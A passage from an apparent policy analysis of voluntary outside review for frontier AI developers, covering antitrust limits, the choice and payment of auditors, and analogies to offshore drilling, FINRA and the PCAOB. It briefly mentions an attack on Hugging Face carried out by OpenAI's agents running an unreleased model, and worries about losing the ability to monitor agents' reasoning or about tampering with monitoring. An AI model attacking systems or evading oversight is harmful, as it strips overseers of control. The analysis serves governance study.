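On September 12, the day Amodei's essay appeared, Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

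Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during that investigation. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed OpenAI had really fired him for warning that developers were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing its intellectual property. Wang warned that other employees who worked closely with such groups could be next.

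OpenAI gave a different account in its statement in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It said an investigation had found that all three researchers violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that the breach went beyond what their open letter described. OpenAI denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It agreed with the letter's call to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring, and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

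Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not described the breach. The three feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify withdrawing from outside review, but in November it signed agreements with four groups. Still, a company can admit reviewers and also punish employees who talk to them too freely. Reviewers learn a lot from unguarded conversations with engineers. Engineers who don't know what the breach was will probably be more careful about what they say, even if OpenAI's account is true.

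In 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for protection from retaliation, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns outside their companies.

### Conviction under competition

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous abilities in its models, used to include a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped this promise. Under the new policy, the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

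Anthropic's change does not prove that its leaders set aside their convictions when these became expensive, because leaders who cared only about the public could have made the same change. Suppose, in the example that opened this section, that joining also delays a product and costs the developer $40 million in lost sales. The shortfall rises from $3 million to $43 million, so its leaders would join only if they valued a dollar of benefit to others at 43 cents or more. If the lost customers go to a careless rival, the benefit to others also shrinks. It could even disappear, and then concern for the public would give the leaders no reason to join.

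This defence is convenient, since every developer can believe its rivals are more careless. It is also hard to test. Amodei still promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely, but Mowshowitz finds no explanation of how he would discover that it couldn't. Embedded evaluators could help, if their findings can change the founders' minds.

The prospectus supports the same conclusion as the new policy. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does, and it expects to lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI. A month earlier, Amodei had written that this kind of self-improvement must be pursued "very carefully, if at all". Altman faces a similar conflict between caution and competition. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes him saying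 in July that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", while OpenAI was competing to release its next model.

Outside review burdens a developer much less than a pause would, so conviction could lead a developer to accept it even if its rivals don't. This may be why Anthropic offered access to evaluators before any rival had agreed to. Reputation more easily explains Altman's matching promise, because refusing would have made OpenAI look worse than its closest competitor. Conviction is less likely to persuade a company's leaders to keep giving evaluators access if the findings repeatedly delay releases, because the company would then face the kind of burden that Anthropic declined in February to bear alone.

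## Why companies stay out

Even leaders who want outside review have to accept its drawbacks. Reviewers need confidential information, and a court or regulator may later obtain what they write about it. Reviews take up specialists' time and can delay a product. A company may also find it harder than expected to withdraw a promise to admit reviewers.

### The costs of joining

A developer's most valuable secrets are its training methods and model weights. A rival could save months of research by learning a training method, and anyone who stole the weights could run the model. Companies usually let reviewers use a model on company systems without giving them the weights. For other secrets, Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few reviewers, on company premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement, or using AI tools to summarise it. They also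 want waiting periods for people who move between reviewers and AI companies.

Companies already rely on similar precautions when they open their records to financial auditors or possible buyers. But a reviewer who has learned a training method will still know it when the waiting period ends. Summaries protect secrets better, but reviewers have to trust that the summaries leave out nothing important.

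A critical report can also become evidence against the company. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) will probably compel AI executives to testify and their companies to produce documents. Companies often have a law firm commission a sensitive review, hoping that the confidentiality of legal advice will cover the findings, but this doesn't always work. When customers sued the bank Capital One over a data breach, a federal court ordered it in 2020 to give them the report that investigators had written for its lawyers. If only lawyers read a report, it also can't improve the company's reputation.

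Many reviewers let the company correct factual errors, but accurate findings can do the most damage. Once a company has read that a safeguard is weak, it will struggle to argue in court that it didn't know. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for good-faith auditing, but this would probably help auditors more than the developers they examine.

Staff time is a smaller burden, but it falls on a few people. A review that occupied 20 specialists for one day a week over six weeks would take 120 working days, about half a year of one person's work. Companies can reduce the work by fixing the timetable, appointing one person to handle questions and reusing documents from earlier reviews. But the people who can answer the questions are often the ones who would otherwise be fixing safety faults, and several review bodies may ask for the same information in different forms. Most hospitals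 that declined to join a patient safety organisation cited workload.

Delay could cost far more. OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year in August 2026. If a new model raised that by a tenth, a 30-day delay would postpone or lose about $330 million in sales, and customers who left for a faster rival might not come back. A company can reduce the delay by letting reviewers start during development and by agreeing on a deadline, such as the 30-day limit in the White House's testing system. But early results may not apply if the developer changes the model shortly before release, and a deadline limits what reviewers have time to find.

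Finally, a voluntary commitment can become binding. The FTC can treat a broken public promise as deception, and its current investigation covers deceptive practices. Legislators can also turn a promise into a legal duty, as Illinois did when it required large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. Companies protect themselves with expiry dates, exit clauses and cautious wording, but these make a promise worth less to outsiders, and a company that uses an exit clause may get more criticism than one that never joined.

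### Two companies deciding whether to join

Even if the benefits of review exceed these costs for the industry, each company may do better by staying out. Suppose two developers are deciding whether to join a review body. If both join, each gains 3 (in invented units). If neither joins, each gains 1. If only one joins, it gains 0 and its rival gains 4, because the company that joins bears the costs alone while the rival releases products sooner.

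If the other developer joins, staying out brings 4 and joining brings 3. If the other stays out, staying out brings 1 and joining brings 0. Staying out is better in both cases, so neither joins and each gets 1, although each would get 3 if both joined.

A penalty can change the result, but it matters when the penalty applies.

| What the companies do | No penalty | Any outsider loses 2 | An outsider loses 2 only if the other has joined |
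|---|---|---|---|
| Both join | 3 each | 3 each | 3 each |
| Only one joins | Joiner 0, outsider 4 | Joiner 0, outsider 2 | Joiner 0, outsider 2 |
| Neither joins | 1 each | −1 each | 1 each |

If every developer that stays out loses 2, for example through a fine, joining becomes each developer's best choice whatever its rival does. A developer that joins gets 3 instead of 2 if its rival also joins, and 0 instead of −1 if its rival stays out. Any penalty above 1 would have the same effect.

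If an outsider loses 2 only when the other company has joined, there are two stable outcomes, one in which both companies join and one in which neither does. Leaving when both have joined would reduce a company's gain from 3 to 2, and joining when neither has would reduce its gain from 1 to 0. Game theorists call each outcome a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no company can do better by changing its own decision alone.

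The outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. Let p be the chance that the other company joins. Joining is worth 3p on average, and staying out is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Joining is better only if p is more than one half. A company that thinks its rival is 40% likely to join will stay out, even if it would join a body that already had members.

Damage to reputation works much like this second kind of penalty, since refusing review hurts a company mainly when most of its rivals have accepted. It can therefore help keep members in an established body even if it isn't enough to start one. An unconditional public promise, like Anthropic's on embedded evaluators, can help by making rivals more confident that they won't be alone in accepting review.

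### What antitrust law allows

The two developers could escape this trap by agreeing that both will join, but antitrust law limits what competitors can agree on. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrict trade. Courts treat some agreements among competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal without studying their effects. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits for competition against its harm.

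An agreement to slow AI development could count as a limit on output, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. The law firm thinks a court would look much more kindly on companies that funded safety research together while each set its own timetable. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* draws a similar line between exchanging technical warnings and coordinating product decisions. Their analysis suggests roughly this ranking:

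| What companies do | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each admits its own outside evaluators | Low, since competitors need not agree on anything |
| Share attack methods, model weaknesses and defences | Low if they leave out commercial plans |
| Test models jointly or write common test methods | Depends on whether the rules shut out rivals |
| Exchange release dates, investment plans or details of unreleased products | Higher |
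| Agree to limit training or delay releases | Highest |

Good intentions are a weak defence against antitrust charges. A society of American engineers once barred its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* recounts that carmakers worked together on cleaner exhaust systems, then agreed not to do better than the law required. European regulators fined them about $1 billion. A review body could cause the same problem if its members treated its minimum safety standard as a maximum.

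Lawyers disagree about agreements to slow down. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the long run. He also thinks the law protects restrictions that support a legitimate collaboration. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, thinks developers have hurt their case by talking about slowing down. He thinks they should have stressed common safety procedures, with later releases as a side effect.

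Restricting benefits to members can also create legal risk, because an advantage that attracts companies to a review body can give outsiders a reason to sue. *The "Safety" Cartel*, published by aicentral, describes Project Glasswing, an Anthropic consortium whose members use the company's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Members got exclusive access to an early version of the model, and an analysis in ProMarket argued that this could violate the Sherman Act.

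Developers have already faced one lawsuit over cooperation. On September 18, 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). They claim that the companies agreed to slow down when Amodei published his September essay and the leaders of the other three endorsed it. Stan (2026) notes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, not internal documents. The plaintiffs also cite Amodei's remark that companies would need an antitrust waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk.

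The subscribers may find it hard to prove that a few public endorsements amounted to an agreement. But they are seeking triple damages, and even a weak case can make a company's lawyers more cautious. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) reports that the subscribers don't object to a company slowing down on its own or asking the government for rules. Their argument therefore gives a developer little reason to refuse evaluators, as long as the developer decides for itself how to respond to the evaluators' findings.

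### Requests for an exemption or guidance

In December 2024, the federal government withdrew its general guidance for companies on working with competitors. The Justice Department and the FTC asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026 and were still working on it in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). One group suggested protecting research collaborations whose members have no more than 25% of the market. A body made up of the leading AI developers would probably exceed that limit.

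Amodei asked in September for a narrow antitrust waiver for certain conversations about safety. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for one. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, was suspicious of companies that asked for both new regulation and an antitrust exemption, saying they want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

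The Justice Department was more open to giving guidance. In a 2014 joint statement, the department and the FTC told companies that sharing technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to break antitrust law. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that officials were considering whether to update this advice for AI. Stanley Woodward, who runs the department's antitrust division, offered to meet any developer with a concern, but said in mid-September that none had asked.

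A developer could also describe a planned collaboration to the department and request a business review letter, in which officials state whether they intend to challenge it. Several experts recommended this in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 17, 2026). Most of them opposed an exemption but thought guidance would be useful. As of early December, Congress and the agencies appear to have provided neither an exemption nor guidance. Guidance would not stop private lawsuits, although a court might take it into account.

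Antitrust law is therefore a good reason to avoid a body that sets the pace of its members' releases, but a weak reason to deny evaluators access. A body would be harder to defend under antitrust law if it sent one developer's engineers to inspect another instead of using its own staff, because the engineers could learn about a competitor's unreleased products.

### Offshore drilling after Deepwater Horizon

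Oil companies faced a similar difficulty after the Deepwater Horizon disaster. In April 2010 an explosion on the rig killed 11 workers, and oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. The government halted deepwater drilling for several months, even for companies that had nothing to do with the accident.

President Obama's commission on the disaster reported in January 2011. It recommended stronger government regulation and an industry safety institute modelled on INPO, the nuclear operators' institute. The new body would set high standards, inspect companies and hold them to account. The commission wanted it to be independent of the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main trade association, because the association also lobbied against regulation.

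The industry created the Center for Offshore Safety that year, but put it inside the American Petroleum Institute. The centre accredits auditors, who check whether a company has a sound system for managing safety. It also collects accident data and publishes combined figures without naming companies. It doesn't send teams of rivals' engineers to inspect rigs, and executives don't gather each year to see one another's ratings.

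Competition helps explain the difference. When INPO began, most American utilities sold electricity in their own territories and had little to lose by showing one another how they ran their reactors. Oil companies bid against one another for the right to drill, and each wants to protect its knowledge of where oil is and how to reach it. The commission recognised that this competition would make an institute harder to run, but still recommended one.

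Competition can't be the whole explanation, because oil companies often share the cost of a well and the information about it. BP's partners owned 35% of the well that exploded. In July 2010, days after the oil stopped flowing, ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell announced a joint $1 billion system for containing future spills. But neither sharing a well nor sharing equipment required companies to let competitors judge how they worked.

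The penalties for staying out were also weaker than in nuclear power. Large oil companies could cover many of their own losses, so no jointly owned insurer could force them to accept inspection. Governments could not easily give up oil, and the drilling halt had ended before the commission reported. Federal rules already required companies to run safety management systems, and from 2013 required independent audits. The centre's audits therefore helped companies comply with the law but did not create the peer pressure that INPO does.

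In 2016 a National Academies committee again urged the offshore oil industry to create an independent safety organisation that every company operating offshore would have to join. AI developers resemble oil companies more than utilities, because they compete directly and guard their methods. They could more easily accept inspection by a review body's own staff than by their rivals' engineers.

### Why Meta and Nvidia object

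Some companies object to the arrangements themselves. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed that an American standards body test advanced models before release. Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* cites a Politico report that Mark Zuckerberg advised Trump by phone against the idea. Meta had also refused to sign the EU's code.

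Zuckerberg argues that developers already have a strong reason to correct their models' behaviour, because customers won't buy a dangerous product. According to Clubic, he distinguishes refusing to sell a faster car until it is safe from refusing to build better cars. This is a reasonable objection to an industry-wide slowdown, but it is less persuasive against outside review, which could help a company find out whether its model is safe.

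Nvidia sells the chips that most leading AI models run on. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, says safety is an engineering problem. In Zee News' *Pace yourself vs Stop Frankenstein*, he says companies should build safe places to test their models, hold back any product they aren't confident about, and pause if it seems to be getting out of control. He thinks market forces are enough to make them do this without new laws. He also says predictions that AI could destroy humanity have no basis in science, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*.

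Huang could still be right, even though Nvidia would probably sell fewer chips if developers trained models more slowly. Engineers inside a company usually know its systems better than outsiders do. If the largest dangers turn out to be exaggerated, a body built to prevent them could waste specialists' time and delay useful products. Companies also lose business over many faults, especially those that customers notice.

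The attack on Hugging Face weakens the argument about markets. Holland & Knight reports that about 95% of OpenAI's agents ran an unreleased research model. Customers could not have punished OpenAI for a product it had not released. Huang's call for safer test environments addresses this danger, but outsiders would still have to trust a company's claim that its environments were safe.

Both companies accept at least some outside review, since they signed the White House accord, which provides for outside auditors. But a company could support voluntary audits and still oppose a body that can set tests for the whole industry.

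### Open-weight developers and smaller rivals

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights so that anyone can download, run and modify the models. Some fear that the largest companies will write safety rules that smaller competitors can't meet. A $1 million audit would cost OpenAI about 0.0025% of its annual revenue at the August rate, but it would cost a start-up with $10 million in annual revenue 10%.

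Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accuses the leading American developers of forming a cartel in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs rules but objects to a small group of companies writing them.

The standards authority planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic lends this concern some support. Hassabis had proposed government oversight and a staff that included open-source representatives. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) says the three companies went ahead without government oversight after a draft White House order failed to win enough support. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李) cites a report by The Information that the effort had stalled after Zuckerberg and Huang objected. Zuckerberg and Huang's opposition may have helped produce a body with less public control over the largest developers.

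Meta and many open-source developers would probably not face the authority's first evaluations. But the authority would decide how capable a model must be before it needs testing, so its founders could influence when their competitors had to accept review. A threshold based on a developer's revenue or spending would protect small companies better, but it could exempt a dangerous model that someone built cheaply by modifying an open-weight one.

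Rules written for companies that keep control of their models are a further problem for open-weight developers. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't monitor how they use it, withdraw it or make everyone install a fix. A rule that required any of these would effectively ban open-weight releases. Open-weight developers may also think a review would add little, because any researcher can already test their models without asking permission.

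Outsiders can't learn from an open-weight model's weights what the developer knew before release or how well the developer protected the model during training. Users can also remove safeguards by training the model further. Since a developer can't recall a dangerous open-weight model, reviewers can do the most good before release, when only the developer can give them access.

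## How a body's rules change who joins and what its review is worth

A review body could win over some critics, such as Aidan Gomez of Cohere, by changing its own rules, but rules that make joining comfortable can also make the findings worthless. A company risks little by joining if it can pick its reviewer, limit what the reviewer sees and block publication, but outsiders then learn little from the review. Taking those powers away lets outsiders trust the findings, though it may leave the body with few members to examine.

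Suppose, with invented numbers, that five developers each have ten serious faults. A lenient body attracts all five and finds one fault at each, five in total. A strict body attracts one developer and finds eight faults. A moderately strict body attracts three and finds five faults at each, 15 in total. The moderately strict body finds the most faults, but it may still leave the public in danger if the two developers that stay out are the most careless.

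Some rules largely avoid this conflict. For example, Transluce plans to list the requests that OpenAI refuses, and a company that refuses none would lose nothing from such a list. Other rules, such as asking for the same documents in three formats, make the conflict worse for no benefit.

### Why companies look for a lenient reviewer

A company that can choose its reviewer has a reason to choose an easy one, but an endorsement will impress nobody if the reviewer endorses everything. *A Model of Forum Shopping* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) analyzes how a company balances these two concerns. In the model, the owner of a product or idea picks a certifier, who examines it and decides whether to endorse it. Potential users then decide whether to adopt it. Certifiers differ in how much weight they give to the owner's interests relative to the users'.

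In a simplified version with invented numbers, part of an AI model's value to customers is publicly known, and the rest is hidden until a reviewer examines the model. The hidden part is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to +10. Customers buy the model if they expect its total value to be at least zero.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Public part of the model's value | −2 | −6 |
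| Average hidden value that would persuade customers | 2 | 6 |
| Lowest hidden value the reviewer can endorse and still persuade them | −6 | 2 |
| Chance of endorsement | 80% | 40% |

Developer A can use a lenient reviewer. If the reviewer endorses every model with a hidden value of −6 or more, the endorsed models have an average hidden value of 2, which is just enough to persuade buyers. Developer B's model looks worse before review, so the same endorsement would not persuade anyone to buy it. B needs a reviewer who rejects every model with a hidden value below 2, even though B's model will then fail the review 60% of the time.

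B can also make a concession, such as a lower price or a promise to pay for damage. If customers value the concession at 2, B can use a reviewer who endorses anything at −2 or above, and B's chance of success rises to 60%.

Both developers choose the most lenient reviewer that customers will still believe. Customers therefore only break even on average, and some buy bad products. A reviewer who cared only about A's customers would reject every model with a hidden value below 2, because it is worth less than nothing to them.

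*The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations* (Chiao, Lerner and Tirole) tested the model on organisations that set technical standards. As predicted, organisations friendlier to a technology's sponsors had higher-quality standards and demanded fewer concessions. But engineers who adopt a technical standard usually know the organisation behind it, whereas few people who use AI models could say which of two evaluators is stricter.

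The model assumes that users punish leniency. If AI customers can't tell a strict evaluator from a lenient one, even a developer with a poor reputation can choose the lenient one. And since customers care mostly about risks to themselves, a developer might find an evaluator strict enough to satisfy them but too lenient to protect the public.

The model helps explain why companies invite reviewers after a scandal, when an easy endorsement would do little for them. An easier review could be enough for a developer with a better reputation, so the strictest evaluators may review more companies in trouble than companies people already trust.

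Secrecy makes it easier for developers to shop around for a pass. Suppose an unsafe model has a 40% chance of passing any one review, and reviewers' mistakes are independent. A developer that secretly tries three reviewers has a 78% chance of getting at least one pass to publish. Farhi, Lerner and Tirole explain in *Fear of Rejection?* (2013) that certifiers often hide the names of failed applicants because applicants fear the stigma. A review body could instead announce each review before it starts, as medical researchers register clinical trials, and later report that it finished or that the company withdrew. Companies would then find it harder to hide a failure, though some would be too nervous to apply.

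### Who picks and pays the reviewer

Banks shopped around in this way before the 2008 financial crisis. They paid agencies to rate their securities and went to a competitor if an agency refused them the top rating (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*). Investors relied on those ratings until the American housing market collapsed.

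The best evidence for a different arrangement comes from factories in Gujarat, India. State rules required the factories to have their pollution audited, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published an experiment on 473 of them in 2013. For about half, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other staff repeated some of the auditors' measurements to check them, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate readings.

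Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in smoke, when 59% actually did. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment would have achieved without the repeat measurements. The audits were also mandatory, and some factories might have refused them if they had been given a choice.

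Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar system for AI. Companies would pay into a common fund in advance, and an administrator would choose the evaluators and pay them as they complete stages of the work. A company could object to an evaluator that had a conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but couldn't choose the replacement. Kalkar and colleagues want a law requiring companies to pay, since companies could stop contributing to a voluntary fund.

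A voluntary body could soften this rule by offering each company a list of qualified evaluators and letting it strike out one or two, as parties to an arbitration often do. This would let the company avoid a reviewer it had good reason to distrust without letting it choose a friendly one.

Even evaluators who never compete on leniency may depend too heavily on one company. Tech Policy Press warns that many evaluators are small enough to be vulnerable. Brundage and colleagues note that other professions worry when a single client provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. If an evaluator earned all its income in equal shares from the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, each would provide almost 17%, which is above both thresholds. To get below them, it would need other clients, donations or money from a common fund.

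### Who governs the body

Companies will join more readily if they have seats on the board, because they can then keep the body from publishing secrets or demanding impossible tests. But they can also use those seats to protect themselves. A clean result from the Global Network Initiative is less convincing because companies hold half the board seats.

One remedy is to limit what company representatives vote on. They know which tests are practical and which documents a thief would want, so they could help write the rules on testing and confidentiality. People with no stake in the companies could decide what to investigate and whether a member had passed. A company would still have a reason to join if it wanted advice and protection for its secrets, but not if it wanted to control its own result.

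Outsiders on the board may not be very independent either. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning that many AI evaluators share friends, colleagues and opinions with staff at the companies they assess. An evaluator who has never taken a developer's money may still overlook the same dangers as the developer's engineers. A mixed board can correct for this only if its members disagree about what to look for.

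Civil society groups on a review body also need a way to check its findings themselves. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined three joint tests by a network of government AI institutes. The institutes that led each test also ran the models. Kenya's institute designed tasks about fraud and translated data for one of the tests, but Adan and colleagues found no record that it ran a model itself. A civil society group could similarly help decide what a review asks without being able to check the answers.

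### How much reviewers see

Giving reviewers deeper access exposes a company to more risk but lets the reviewers vouch for more. Brundage and colleagues divide this scale into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each level shows how confident readers can be in an audit's conclusions, whether good or bad.

| Level | Time | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with some internal information | Concealment, undisclosed systems and gaps between documents and practice |
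| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Important systems without their safeguards, internal records and staff in several departments | Problems outside the sample and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, decisions and relevant staff, with continuous monitoring | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Hardware, tamper-evident records and sites inspected at short notice | Completely new methods of evasion |

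At AAL-1, auditors mostly take the company's word for what they can't test. At AAL-2, they repeat some of its tests and check whether staff followed the release procedure. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if serious investment began soon. They guessed that these two levels would cost several million dollars a year. A leading developer could easily afford that, and would probably worry more about letting auditors see everything.

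Low assurance levels make it easier for a nervous company to start, but the company may exaggerate what the audit covered. In one of Brundage and colleagues' examples, AAL-1 auditors spend three weeks on a system and find no evidence that it can reliably help with new cyberattacks. That result could be correct even if the company were running a more dangerous model internally, and it could become outdated if someone added a tool to the system the next day. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company and withdraw a conclusion when the facts behind it change.

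Companies sometimes have good reasons to refuse access. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes how its members use outside assessments "where appropriate", which is reasonable unless the company alone decides what is appropriate. Kalkar and colleagues borrow a better procedure from the EU's Digital Services Act. The reviewer explains why it needs the information, the company may offer an alternative, and a neutral arbitrator settles any dispute. If the company never provides the information, reviewers report that they couldn't reach a conclusion, so the company can't pass by withholding evidence.

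Engineers may also be able to reduce the risk that a review exposes a company's secrets. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes protected hardware that would let reviewers measure a model's internal workings without seeing its weights. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and the UK institute have tried a related technique, but only on small systems that no customer used.

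### What the public reads and when the company may reply

Keeping findings secret attracts companies that fear bad publicity, and it can make staff more candid, as American nuclear operators found. But outsiders can't trust findings they never see. Kalkar and colleagues suggest giving different readers different amounts of detail. The company and the body that supervises evaluators would get the full report, and policymakers would get anonymous lessons from many reviews. The public would get a short statement of what the evaluators examined, what they concluded and what they couldn't assess.

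A body can also delay publication to give a company time to improve. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges, keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls private for 12 months and publishes them only if the firm hasn't fixed the problems by then. This rewards firms for fixing faults quickly. But clients may rely on a firm for a year without knowing about its problems, and a year is a long time in AI. A review body for developers would need a shorter delay, and no delay for a fault that put people in immediate danger.

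Most companies will want to read a report before anyone else does. They may spot an error or a trade secret, but they may also wear the reviewers down with objections. When GAO audits a federal agency, it avoids much of this pressure by printing the agency's written comments in the report, along with GAO's response. Readers can then judge the objections for themselves, so an agency has little to gain from a weak one.

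An AI reviewer could follow the same practice and also publish any change it made to a finding after the company replied. Kalkar and colleagues propose having a separate panel settle technical disputes and testing a developer's repairs before accepting that a fault is gone. A fixed deadline for comments would keep a company from using the process to delay bad news and would put little burden on an honest company.

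### Sanctions and entry requirements

A voluntary body can't punish a member by more than membership is worth. If membership brings a company $8 million more than it costs, the company will quit rather than pay a $10 million fine. The body can raise the cost of quitting by taking a deposit when the company joins. If the company would also lose a $15 million deposit by leaving in the middle of a review, paying the fine would be cheaper than quitting. But a large deposit would scare off some applicants, and small developers couldn't afford it unless it was scaled to their revenue.

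Publicity is an easier sanction to impose. When a member leaves, the body can announce it, name the unfinished review and list the faults the company had agreed to fix. This would do little to a company unless customers and officials were watching it closely. Expulsion is riskier for the public, because reviewers lose access to a company just when they have found something wrong. It makes sense mainly for a member that has already stopped cooperating.

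Entry requirements create a similar problem. If the body admits only companies with good security and a record of careful testing, membership is a sign of quality, but the companies that most need review are excluded. If it admits any company that signs a form, it can end up like the early Responsible Care programme, whose members included many of the dirtier chemical companies.

Graded membership is a compromise in which a developer could enter at a low grade by accepting a limited review, then earn a higher one by accepting a deeper review and fixing the faults it finds. Farhi and colleagues point out that a low grade can itself carry a stigma, so some companies might prefer to stay out. Others might stay at the lowest grade indefinitely and advertise their membership. The body could discourage this by putting the grade in its logo and setting a date by which each member must move up or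 leave.

### FINRA and the accounting board

Two privately run American bodies have strong powers, and people who design AI review bodies often cite them. One is FINRA, the securities brokers' self-regulatory organisation, which took its present form in 2007 under a 1938 law that authorised such associations. It inspects its members and can fine them or bar people from the industry. Much of its money comes from members' fees. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government's financial regulator, approves its rules and hears appeals.

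Legal powers did not prevent serious failures at FINRA's predecessor. In 1996 the SEC found that it had not properly policed dealers on the Nasdaq stock market, who were keeping the gap between buying and selling prices artificially wide. The predecessor owned Nasdaq and was heavily influenced by the dealers. It agreed to spend $100 million on better supervision. FINRA's board now has more members from outside the industry than from inside it.

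The limits of FINRA's authority contributed to another failure. Between 2003 and 2005, its predecessor received several warnings that the financier Allen Stanford was running a fraud, which eventually cost investors billions of dollars. A review FINRA commissioned in 2009 found that staff had missed chances to investigate, partly because they doubted that their authority covered the certificates his bank sold. AI reviewers could make the same mistake if their agreement covered only released models and the danger came from an internal one.

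The PCAOB supervises auditors rather than the companies they audit. Congress created it in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed. In 2000, Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for its audit and another $27 million for other work, so the auditor had a lot to lose by upsetting its client. The law that created the PCAOB also banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit.

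The SEC appoints the PCAOB's board and approves its budget, which listed companies and brokers have to fund. The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years, and it can fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies. But each company still chooses and pays its own auditor. Kalkar and colleagues use the PCAOB's fees as a model for a fund that would pay AI evaluators. This would go further than the PCAOB's fees, which pay only for supervising auditors.

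Some evidence suggests that supervision helps. A 2020 study by Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett found that share prices responded more strongly to companies' earnings reports after the inspections began, which suggests that investors trusted the reports more. Yet in 46% of the audits they examined in 2023, inspectors found that the auditor had gathered too little evidence to support its opinion. The board deliberately picks many risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

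The inspectors have also been a weak point. From 2015 to 2017, people at the audit firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. Some of the information came from board employees who hoped to work at KPMG or had just moved there. The SEC fined KPMG $50 million in 2019. AI evaluators hire from a much smaller group of specialists, so they have more reason to require a waiting period before staff move between evaluators and developers.

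A private copy of either body could not keep companies from leaving. China refused for years to let the PCAOB inspect auditors on its territory. It allowed inspections in 2022, after Congress threatened to remove those auditors' clients from American stock exchanges. A private AI review body could expel a developer, but the developer could continue to sell its models.

The private body would also have to request documents that a body with legal backing could demand, and its income would depend on members' willingness to pay. It would be more vulnerable to lawsuits too. An expelled AI developer could sue it for harming competition, whereas American judges have generally protected FINRA from claims for damages over its regulatory decisions. But legislators can take legal backing away. In 2025 the House passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its work to the SEC, although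 the proposal failed in the Senate.

### An auditor of auditors for AI

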